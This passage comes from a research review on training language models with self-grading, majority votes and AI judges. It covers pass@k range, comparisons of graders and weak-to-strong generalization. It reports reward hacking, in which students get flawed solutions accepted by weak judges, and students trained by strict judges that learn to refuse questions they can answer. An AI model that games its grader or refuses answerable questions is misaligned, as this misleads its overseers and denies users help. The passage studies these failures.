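This is positive when p is above one half and negative below, so each problem moves towards its current favourite. While p is between about 0.21 and 0.79, a small nudge also makes the next push larger in the direction of the nudge. Undecided problems therefore amplify a shared bias, and confident ones resist it. Adding up the amplification until the problems have settled gives a critical number of problems:

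critical N ≈ 2.6 ÷ (λ² × ln[largest push ÷ starting push])

Here λ measures how strongly the shared preference moves each answer, and the 2.6 comes from simulations. If the student starts 62 per cent sure of its favourite on each problem, the largest push is 0.096 and the starting push is 0.058, so the logarithm of their ratio is about 0.51. With λ = 0.1, the critical number is about 510, and in Ding's simulations it was 536. The critical number is close to the threshold of He and colleagues only because λ was set to 0.1, and nobody has measured λ in a language model.

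Ding then trained a small neural network, without labels, to say which of two groups of digits has the larger sum. A design that cancels any shared push never collapsed, and collapse came back when Ding added a shared push by hand. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network. Ding also tried to predict from the untrained network which runs would collapse, but the forecasts were right in 71 per cent of cases, no better than always forecasting collapse. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on some other pattern unrelated to the sums. Ding did not run any of these experiments on a language model.

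### Counting the problems a student can solve

He et al. conclude from TTRL's win over the vote that the student can solve a broader range of problems than before. The win doesn't establish this, because a vote misses every problem on which the right answer appears but a wrong one appears more often. The usual test of range is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If one of four attempts at a problem is right, pass@1 is 25 per cent, pass@2 is 50 per cent because three of the six possible pairs contain the right attempt, and pass@4 is 100 per cent.

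Training can move pass@1 and pass@k in opposite directions. In the earlier three-question test, full sharpening raised pass@1 from 40 to 67 per cent but lowered pass@10 from 93 to 67.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in students trained on answer keys, across mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained students scored higher with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. The table gives its scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

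| Updates | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the first 150 updates brought most of the gain in pass@1 with almost no loss in pass@256. The next 300 added 3.2 points to pass@1 and took 4.4 from pass@256. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit for this kind of training. Results differed when a teacher supplied reasoning from outside the model. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning raised the whole pass@k curve, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains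 in both pass@1 and pass@256 from adding a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of the student's ability.

### Longer runs and closer measurements

One reply was that the training runs had been too short. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that *ProRL*, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, found a lasting expansion in what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, and plateaus on others.

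Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, questions the measurements on both sides. Pass@100 and pass@101 are computed from largely the same attempts, so a few problems may be enough to keep one curve below another over a long range of k. Yang's test requires clear evidence of both a lead at small k and a deficit at larger k. Of nine public models tested under ordinary length limits, only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after correcting for multiple tests. Three of the four models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence were among those that failed.

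A tight length limit also hid one base model's range. With 8,000 tokens per attempt, the base model ran out of room in 31 per cent of attempts and its trained version in 12 per cent, and there was no crossing. With 32,000, few attempts ran out of room and a clear crossing appeared.

Yang then tested four models with the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems, after removing problems that overlapped with the training set of DeepScaleR, one of the four. The figures are the trained model's lead over its base model, in percentage points.

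| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

Both smaller models passed the test for a real crossing, so longer training did not prevent one for ProRL on mathematics, though ProRL's claims of expansion were mainly about other tasks. Neither 7B model showed a reliable loss. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) claims in its subtitle that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. If AceReason had such a loss, it did not show within 128 attempts. In Yang's training runs with a 1.5B model, four students trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A student trained to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

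The losses came from few problems. Hard problems improved on average, but the solve rate fell to zero on 2 to 3 per cent of those the base model could solve. On two AIME problems that the base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each, ProRL succeeded 105 times on one and never on the other. On the lost problems, the trained models kept repeating a single wrong answer, often the base model's most common one, even though the reward used in training was accurate.

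Chen and colleagues attribute such losses to overtraining. Training usually samples eight attempts per problem. A problem solved once in eight attempts has an estimated pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is effectively 1, so further training on it can't raise that figure and may make the student's answers less varied. In their run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three quarters of the training added 0.4 points to pass@1 on two hard benchmarks and cut pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6.

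Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. The student solved some of these during training, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a problem 0.2 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing it 256 times in a row. A second experiment gives stronger evidence of new ability. When Chen and colleagues updated the student only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. With ordinary GRPO, the student learns nothing from such problems. Their version gives each wrong attempt a reward of −1, which makes the student's usual errors less likely and everything else more likely.

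Some of the lost range may be recoverable. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) finds that trained students solving Countdown puzzles no longer begin their answers in certain ways, but can still complete such answers when given the opening. Changes aimed at the opening step restored up to 38 per cent of the lost solutions without lowering pass@1.

All these students had an answer key. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) locates the harm in problems where the model sometimes gives the right answer but gives a wrong one more often. On those problems, a key still rewards the right answer whenever it appears, whereas a majority vote penalises it. So there is little reason to expect a student trained by majority vote to keep more of its range than one trained with a key. TTRL's best-known result is also within the range of its starting model. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B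 got 83.4 per cent of MATH-500 right on single attempts, and Chen and colleagues found that the untrained model solves 96.2 per cent within 256 attempts.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k can also exaggerate what a base model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. On a multiple-choice test such as GPQA, almost any model reaches 100 per cent in a few dozen attempts. The problem is smaller in programming, where guesses rarely pass a full set of tests, and Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing there.

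For mathematics, they read the reasoning by hand, checking problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On a set of school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18. Among the rarely solved problems in this group, the base model had a sound solution for five of the six they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Most of the base model's rare successes were therefore real, but the AIME check covers only a few problems, and the disputed losses in Yang's tests are about two points.

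## Experiments that change only the grader

Experiments that changed only the grader have mostly contradicted claim (b), that self-grading trains a better student than a stronger grader would. But the stronger grader often produces only a slightly better student, even when it has far more knowledge than the student.

### Early results with AI feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained a small Google model, PaLM 2 XS, to summarise Reddit posts. A labelling model compared pairs of summaries, and a separate reward model trained to predict its preferences scored the student's new summaries. The labelling model was the much larger PaLM 2 L in one run and a version of PaLM 2 XS in another. Human raters preferred the trained student's summaries to the starting model's 71 per cent of the time with the larger labeller and 68 per cent with the same-size one. The difference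 was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The larger model's labels agreed with people's preferences on 78.0 per cent of pairs and the smaller model's on 62.7 per cent, where guessing would give 50. This 15-point gap in the labels led to a gap of only 3 points in the result. Length may explain some of this, because a weak grader can teach a student to write more just as well as a strong one can. Students trained on AI feedback wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and after a statistical correction for length both win rates fell to 59 per cent.

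The small labeller had general training in following instructions, while the student had trained on summaries, so this was not quite self-grading. Lee and colleagues also ran a strict case on helpful conversation, in which the student's starting model scored each answer directly. Raters preferred the trained student to the starting model 66 per cent of the time. They did not do a matching run with a larger grader, so the result shows that self-grading can work but not how it compares with grading by a larger model. On summaries, letting the small labeller score answers directly, without a reward model in between, raised the win rate from 68 to 74 per cent, a bigger change than the larger labeller produced.

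In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) studied students trained to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from the stronger GPT-4, as developers often did at the time. For most of the open models they tried, GPT-4's feedback raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by more than ten points. But students trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better, and adding GPT-4's feedback to that training helped little or not at all. The same happened when Claude supplied both the answers and the feedback.

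So the feedback mostly made up for a weak teacher. A grader can look valuable only because the student started from poor answers, so it is risky to compare graders across papers that prepared their students differently. The design favoured feedback, because each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher, which added some imitation to the "feedback" runs, and because the grader was also the test judge. Feedback still did no better than imitation, which makes the conclusion more convincing.

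### Six graders for the same questions

Yue and Vance made the most thorough comparison, with 814 training runs. Their students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". A right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering scores better on average only if the student is right more than half the time. Each run trains on 750 questions from TriviaQA, PopQA or Natural Questions, and the test uses about 750 others from the same collection.

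For self-grading, the student answers every training question 32 times before training starts. If at least 20 of the answers agree, that answer becomes the key for the question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earns a reward. These votes stay fixed during training, unlike those in TTRL.

The table gives scores on new questions, averaged over the three collections. The scores are computed with the same reward scheme, using true answers, and multiplied by 100. A student that always abstained would score 50. The strict and lenient graders are the same model with different thresholds for accepting an answer.

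| Training grader | Qwen student | Llama student | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 59.8 | 73.5 | 66.7 |
| Answer key | 65.3 | 74.8 | 70.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.1 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| Student's own vote | 64.9 | 74.8 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, lenient | 59.6 | 73.8 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict | 64.3 | 67.6 | 66.0 |

Training with the student's own vote as the grader came within 0.2 points of training with the answer key, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1 points below to 0.7 above. The gap was this small partly because the key for Natural Questions was poor. It matched answers against a few short reference strings and rejected more than a third of the answers that a later audit accepted. The Llama student trained with it scored below the untrained model. Four of the six Qwen students ended up answering "I don't know" to everything, and the table leaves those runs out. On the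 other two collections, where the keys were better, training with the student's own vote scored about 1.2 points lower on average than training with the key.

Most of that deficit comes from the Qwen student on TriviaQA, which scored 3.4 points lower with its own vote than with the key. This student was overconfident. When 20 to 25 of its 32 answers agreed, the vote rewarded the common answer, which was right only 47 per cent of the time. Requiring 27 matching answers eliminated the deficit in two runs. But finding the right threshold takes some questions with known answers, so the method still needs some labels.

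Sonnet's lead of 2.0 points over the own vote was largest on Natural Questions. A judge that could see the correct answer led by 3.1 points on the four combinations of student and collection where Yue and Vance tried it. Sonnet also carried out the audit that decided which test answers were right, with the reference answers in view, and this could have inflated the lead. Human annotators agreed with the audit on 93 per cent of the items they checked, so this is unlikely to account for the whole lead.

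### How much of the grader's knowledge reached the student

A two-point lead is modest for a grader with so much more information than a 7-billion-parameter student. Yue and Vance compared the student's answers to each new question before and after training. When the grader was the answer key, Sonnet or the judge given the correct answer, training turned 1.5 to 2.0 answers in a hundred from wrong to right and 1.1 to 1.5 from right to wrong. Training on the student's own vote, which uses no outside information, also changed a few answers each way. After subtracting these background changes, the extra information in the other three graders accounted for a gain of 0.4 to 1.2 answers in a hundred.

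A well-informed grader might still have taught the student when to abstain. To check, Yue and Vance compared each trained student with the untrained one, which answered every question 32 times. It abstained where those answers agreed least, and as often as the trained student did. Students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the correct answer scored 1.0 above it, both within the margin of error. Training had mainly taught the student to do with one answer per question what it previously needed 32 to do.

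This is because, as noted earlier, a reward only selects among the student's own answers. Suppose a student names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 22 of 32 attempts and Canberra in 8. Its own vote would reward Sydney, while Sonnet would reward Canberra. After enough training with Sonnet as the grader, the student might answer Canberra, but that would not help it name the capital of Brazil. The habit of answering when it is sure and abstaining when it isn't does carry over to new questions, and the student's own vote can teach that too.

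Sharma and colleagues illustrate the drawback of relying on the student's own answers with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The student's answers cluster around the 40th percentile and the teacher's around the 80th. Training the student with a grader that compares pairs of its answers by their true quality improves it, but leaves it well below the teacher, because almost none of its answers are good enough to be worth reinforcing. Imitating the teacher works better. The result could reverse if the student sometimes produced answers above the 80th percentile, since feedback could then make those answers common and make the student better than its teacher.

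If the students in Yue and Vance's experiment had answered whenever their usual answer was right and abstained otherwise, they would have averaged about 81 points. Sonnet's students averaged 72. A better grader therefore had plenty of room to help, but it could not pass on its knowledge of individual facts through rewards for other facts.

Grader errors about individual answers also did not carry over to new questions. One artificial grader rewarded an arbitrary but fixed 35 per cent of wrong answers. After training, this grader rewarded 83 to 85 per cent of the student's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35 to 36 per cent of its wrong answers to new questions, about what chance would give.

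A student can, however, apply a style of answering to any question. With a judge from the OLMo family, the Llama student began answering Natural Questions in full sentences, and it corrected about a third of the answers it had previously got wrong. With the answer key as the grader, it corrected 12 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the new form of the answers, since nothing suggests that the OLMo judge had more knowledge. Someone comparing only the final scores would have credited the improvement to a better grader.

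### What a strict grader can take away

Each judge in this experiment returned a probability that an answer was correct, and Yue and Vance set the threshold for a reward. At the usual threshold of one half, Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the untrained students' answers, many of them wrong. Its students learned to answer nearly everything and barely improved. The researchers then raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35 per cent of answers, which for the Llama student meant rejecting any answer the judge rated below about 98 per cent.

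Before training, the Llama student knew the capitals of 187 former states on Yue and Vance's list. After training on PopQA with the strict judge, it refused to answer for 98 per cent of them, including Rome for the Roman Empire and Belgrade for Yugoslavia, but still answered for nearly all present-day states. None of the questions on the list had appeared in training. The student still knew most of the answers, since it gave the right capital for 94 per cent of the former states it had refused when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

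The cause was twelve of the 750 training questions, all about former states. The student answered all twelve correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of the answers. To confirm this, Yue and Vance replaced the live judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from another judge and changed only the verdicts on those twelve questions.

| Training answers rejected, out of twelve | Known capitals refused, Llama | Known capitals refused, Qwen |
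|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The verdicts were strict throughout these runs, so the Llama student refused many capitals even with all twelve answers accepted. When more lenient verdicts accepted as many answers as the answer key did, changing the same twelve verdicts raised its refusals from 5 to 90 per cent. The student had generalised from doubt about particular answers to refusing a kind of question, including most of the capitals that its own strict judge would have accepted.

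Using several judges did not prevent this. An equally strict majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and its students refused 85 per cent (Qwen) and 95 per cent (Llama) of the capitals they had known. The judges came from different developers but rejected many of the same correct answers. With their own votes as the grader, the students lost only 9 and 11 per cent of the capitals, and with Sonnet they lost none.

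Self-grading therefore beat some outside graders, but these judges were roughly the student's size, so the result doesn't support claim (b). It does show that using an outside grader can be worse than using none. The usual measurements would not detect the loss, because students trained with equally strict but random rejections refused about as many known answers in total, though spread over other subjects.

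It is unclear how often this happens outside short factual questions. A student can easily drop a whole subject by answering "I don't know", but many tasks have no equivalent answer. Yue and Vance considered a second experiment on open-ended requests that a model could refuse, but the judges' mistaken rejections did not cluster by category there, so the task could not test the effect.

### When the grader can be fooled

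Mathematical solutions give a student model more ways to influence a grader than one-word answers do. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on the GSM8K word problems, using judges that saw a solution but not the correct answer. Wang recorded the share of test answers the judge accepted for eleven of the twelve student-judge pairings, and it rose during training in all eleven. But greedy accuracy, the score when a model always picks its most likely next token, never rose by more than 4 points in any of the twelve. A rise that small could be chance on a test of 200 problems.

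The table shows the pairings with Qwen2.5 judges after 150 updates. Accuracy is the share of test problems solved with greedy decoding. The last two columns give the share of wrong training answers that the judge accepted in the final 50 of those updates. All figures are percentages.

| Training grader | Accuracy, 0.5B student | Accuracy, 1.5B student | Wrong answers accepted, 0.5B | Wrong answers accepted, 1.5B |
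|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33 | 61 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | 43 | 99 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25 | 59 | 86 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 61 | 47 | 54 |
| Answer key | 32 | 65 | – | – |

The wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B student correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then wrote "5 (Randy) + 8 (Peter) + 28 (Quincy) = 31 pictures", when the total is 41. The 7B judge, the strongest of the Qwen2.5 judges, accepted the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

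Wang tested whether the judges were responsible for the lack of progress by repeating the training with the answer key as the reward. On 500 test problems, the larger student gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6) and the smaller one gained 2.2 (interval −1.5 to 5.9). The larger student therefore learned something from correct rewards that it did not learn from the judges' rewards. The smaller student made no clear progress even with correct rewards, so its failure to improve is little evidence about the judges. However, its collapse to 9 per cent under the weakest Qwen2.5 judge is evidence about that judge, because nothing similar happened with the answer key.

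The 1.5B student trained with the 1.5B judge is the closest case to self-grading, because the two models have the same origin and size and solve about the same share of the test problems. This student finished 18 points below the one trained with the 7B judge. Before it collapsed, however, it had briefly gained 3.7 points, about the same as the best gain under the 7B judge (3.4 points). Stopping both runs at their best would have left almost no difference, so in this experiment the stronger grader mainly limited the damage from further training.

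The measured gain in accuracy also depends on the sampling method. After 50 updates with the 3B judge, the larger student's accuracy rose by 23 points when it sampled answers with the usual randomness, but by only 3.5 points when it chose the most likely token at each step. Its random answers had become more like its best guess, an effect called sharpening. Reporting only the 23-point gain would have made it look as if the judge had greatly improved the student's ability, when it had contributed very little.

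Within each family of judges, the larger model was fooled less during training. Across families, size was a poor predictor. With the smaller student, the share of wrong answers accepted late in training was 47 per cent for the 7B Qwen2.5 judge, 76 per cent for an 8B Llama judge and 89 per cent for a 7B OLMo judge. How reliably the judge had scored right answers above wrong ones before training was a better predictor. With only twelve pairings, Wang could not tell whether the judge's own ability or its lead over the student matters more. Wang also cites Raychev and colleagues' study of creative writing, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, in which the grader's size was the most decisive factor even when the grader was already far larger than the student.

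These results look much worse for weak graders than those of Yue and Vance, probably in part because Yue and Vance penalised their students for drifting from the starting model and Wang did not. When Yue and Vance removed the penalty and trained Llama with a lenient judge, its accuracy on test questions fell from 74.9 per cent before training to 38.6 per cent in two runs. The penalty protects a student from a bad grader, but it may also limit how much the student can learn from a good one, which could partly explain why Sonnet's knowledge made so little difference.

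### Several graders for one rubric

Ye and colleagues' HealthBench experiment had no run with a stronger training grader. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) come closer to providing one in *Judging the Judges*. They trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with five different graders, all using the same rubrics, and later added GPT-4o as a sixth. Each grader read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single rating. The student never graded itself, so the experiment can't test claim (b) directly, but it shows how much a more capable grader helps.

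GPT-4o-mini scored the finished students on the English part of HealthBench, and GLM-5.3-Flash, from a different developer, then rescored most of them.

| Training grader | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 25.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
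| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |

The choice among the original five graders changed the student's score by up to 4.3 points, about as much as training with the weakest of them improved the untrained model. The graders' capability does not explain how their students ranked. GPT-4o is larger than GPT-4o-mini and cost about eighteen times as much to use in training, but its student did no better than GPT-4o-mini's under either test judge. GPT-4o-mini's student tied for first with DeepSeek's only when GPT-4o-mini was also the test judge.

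Graders differed in how strictly they applied the rubric. One training question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, and the rubric required a clear statement that they should not. The student's answer defended overriding the refusal. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. In four runs that paired these two graders, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in more than 99 per cent of their serious disagreements.

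Liu and colleagues used such disagreements to improve the reward. Averaging the ratings of two graders was no better than using the better grader alone. But when the program also ignored answers on which the two strongly disagreed, by setting their advantage to zero, the score for one pair rose from 30.7 to 34.7. The best combination, which also gave more weight to the more confident grader, reached 36.4 and stayed ahead when GLM-5.3-Flash did the scoring. This method depends on the graders making different mistakes, so it would not have helped with the former-state capitals, where most of the judges made the same mistake.

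The smaller differences in the table call for caution. On a subset of 1,000 questions, slightly loosening the rule for ignoring disagreements, so that it dropped 2 per cent of answers instead of 5, lowered the score from 33.0 to 27.3, a larger change than the whole spread among the five graders. The published intervals for HealthBench cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, so some of the differences between graders may be due to chance.

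A limit on answer length can also reverse the ranking. In a test that capped answers at about 1,000 tokens, the student trained with gpt-oss-120b reached the cap on 97 per cent of its answers. It scored 20.8, below the untrained model's 26.6, although it had comfortably beaten that model when it had room to finish. On the multiple-choice GPQA test, averaged over ten orders of the options, the students of the five original graders scored between 36.1 and 38.4 per cent, and the untrained model scored 37.0.

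### Small students and short tasks

Most of the students whose size these papers report have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the tasks are short. Yue and Vance's student models had at most 32 tokens for an answer and no room to reason. This makes the effect of a grader's verdict easy to see, but it also rules out the most likely way a better grader could help, which is by teaching reasoning habits. A habit such as checking the last sum in a calculation applies to every problem, while a fact about one country is little help with questions about another. A grader that noticed the error in Randy's pictures would have taught something more general than the number 41.

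A longer task also contains more decisions to reward or discourage. In Gandhi and colleagues' software-agent experiment, where the grader could credit individual steps, GPT-5.4 was a better grader than the 27-billion-parameter student on the AppWorld tasks. This single experiment suggests that tests with short answers may understate the value of a strong grader.

Larger students might change the comparison in either direction, because they produce more good answers for a grader to choose from but are also better graders. The tests with smaller models don't show a simple trend. Yue and Vance repeated their main measurements in another 446 runs with three smaller students, which picked up their judges' doubts about kinds of question more weakly than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students had.

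## Students that outdo the source of their labels

Claim (c), that a student is more accurate than the labels it learned from, has much stronger support than claim (b). Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. In a smaller group of studies, the student instead learns from labels or word-by-word corrections from a copy of itself.

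### A weak labeller and a stronger student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to study how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and a small model stood in for the people. They first trained the small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained a second copy of the larger model on true labels, to find out how well it could have done. Researchers usually express the result as the performance gap recovered:

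gap recovered = (student − labeller) ÷ (student trained on true labels − labeller)

The figure is 0 per cent if the student matches its labeller and 100 per cent if it does as well as the copy trained on true labels. It is negative if the student does worse than the labeller.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used the same design with public models. GPT-2 supplied the labels, and the student was Qwen-14B. On SciQ, where a model has to say whether an answer to a science question is right, GPT-2 scored 64.7 per cent, the student 77.9 and the copy trained on true labels 93.4. The student therefore recovered 46 per cent of the gap (13.2 of 28.7 points). On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it recovered only 4 per cent, beating GPT-2 by one point and finishing 24 points below the copy trained on true labels.

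Results in the original experiments varied just as much. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered about a tenth and rarely more than a fifth. A training grader for open-ended answers has to predict preferences, so the weaker result is more relevant to self-grading.

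Burns and colleagues improved results on the language tasks by mixing the student's own predictions into the labels. The target for each example is usually the average of the weak label and the student's prediction, with the prediction first rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the labeller gives an answer a 30 per cent chance of being right and the student gives it a high probability, which rounds to 1. The target becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.65, so it now favours "right" instead of "wrong". With this addition, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap.

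Lang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the student knows the answer to a question. If the student probably does, its own label replaces the weak one. Otherwise, the method adjusts the weak label towards the labels of similar questions. The table gives the percentage of the gap recovered. CosmosQA tests reading comprehension that requires common sense.

| Labels for the Qwen-14B student | SciQ | CosmosQA | BoolQ |
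|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | 46 | 21 | 4 |
| Half GPT-2's, half the student's own | 61 | 27 | −11 |
| The student's own where it probably knows, otherwise GPT-2's, adjusted | 65 | 35 | 15 |

Using the student's own predictions helped on two tasks, but on BoolQ the half-and-half method left the student less accurate than GPT-2. Using a classifier to decide when to trust the student avoided this, but it needed more outside information because the classifier had been trained on other datasets with known answers.

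### How a student can lose its labeller's errors

The simplest explanation is that random errors average out. Suppose a labeller is right 70 per cent of the time, makes its mistakes at random, and labels ten questions so similar that the student treats them alike. About seven of the labels will be right, so a student that gives all ten questions the majority label will get them all right. The errors don't average out this way if the mistakes follow a rule.

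A student can also learn to use features that its labeller can't. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small image classifier that learns from a simpler one. In its illustration, a picture of a dog may contain a face, which is easy to recognise, a tail, which is harder, or both. The simple classifier can use faces but guesses when a picture has only a tail. When a picture has both, the simple classifier labels it correctly because of the face, and the student can learn from such pictures that tails also mean "dog". The student then gets the tail-only pictures right, including many that its labeller got wrong.

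When training data is plentiful, the student outdoes its labeller early in training. Oh and colleagues prove that the student can reach almost perfect accuracy on new pictures while it still disagrees with many of its training labels. In their experiments, further training until the student fitted every label brought its error back up to about the labeller's. Burns and colleagues had also needed to stop some runs early.

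Language models start with far more knowledge than these classifiers, so weak labels may mainly indicate which part of that knowledge to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a version of this for a two-layer network. Pretraining has already narrowed the feature that matters for the task to a small set of directions, and the weak labels pick out the right one. The number of examples needed depends on the size of that set, not on the much larger number of inputs. The network also keeps what it knew about other tasks. However, the proof doesn't show that the student outperforms its labeller on the task, because the labeller's error limits how precisely the student can find the direction.

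Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can beat its labeller without the kind of advantage that all of the accounts above give it. Their labeller and student are the same kind of linear model and train by the same rule, and the student sees only the labeller's labels for new inputs. If the model has 1,000 coefficients and the student gets 1,000 or more labelled examples, it can solve for all the coefficients and becomes an exact copy. With fewer examples, it loses some of what the labeller learned, and it does better than the labeller if that is mostly noise and worse if it is mostly signal.

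The student outperforms its teacher when the number of examples falls within a range that depends on how noisy the original labels were and how the inputs vary. This range can consist of two separate intervals. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues in which the student also lost its advantage when given too many labels from a weak model. Zeinalpour and Najafi's proofs cover only linear and random-feature models, which are much simpler than language models.

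### A more accurate labeller is not always a better one

The student's own limits decide which of the labeller's errors it picks up. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for students that can only make predictions of a certain form and choose the closest fit to their labels. Any labeller's error then splits into a part that the student can reproduce and a part that it can't. Measured as mean squared error,

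labeller's error = reproducible part + other part

student's error = reproducible part + floor

A student beats its labeller whenever the part of the labeller's error that the student can't reproduce is larger than the error the student would still have after training on true labels.

Two labellers with the same error can produce very different students. In one example in the paper, the labellers' average error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would follow if the student's error had a floor of 2 and the labellers' error were made up of parts of 4 and 1. The student's error would then be 2 + 1 = 3 if it could reproduce only the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it could reproduce only the larger.

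In another of Li and Cai's examples, two labellers have errors of 3.25 and 11.25, and their students end up with errors of 4.25 and 8.25. Only the second student beats its labeller, yet the first student is much better. A student may therefore satisfy claim (c) only because its labels were poor. Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data would be enough to tell which labeller to trust here, because the models make the same predictions in a second possible world where the labellers' roles are reversed. A small number of true labels would be enough. These results are for linear students, but an experiment on language models described below is consistent with the general point that a labeller's accuracy doesn't determine what the student inherits.

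A labeller's errors can also do more harm when it labels unfamiliar material. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur or noise. For 11 of the 19, the stronger student was less accurate than the weak model.

Jeon and colleagues noticed that weak models differ much more from one another on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so they trained several and let the student learn how much weight to give each one, starting with examples on which all the weak models agreed. In most cases, the student gave the most weight to the most accurate weak model, without access to any true labels. On unfamiliar data, the method beat the best alternative by 33 per cent in preference training and by more than 50 per cent in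 classifying images and text. It only helps if at least one of the weak models is still reliable.

### When the student is its own labeller

In weak-to-strong experiments, the student is the more capable model. Qwen-14B would have scored 93.4 per cent on SciQ with true labels, so its beating GPT-2's 64.7 per cent is not very surprising. In the HealthBench result, the larger model loses, and GPT-5 supplied no labels that could have helped the student recover its own ability. The success of weak-to-strong training therefore lends little support to claims that a self-graded student has overtaken a larger model.

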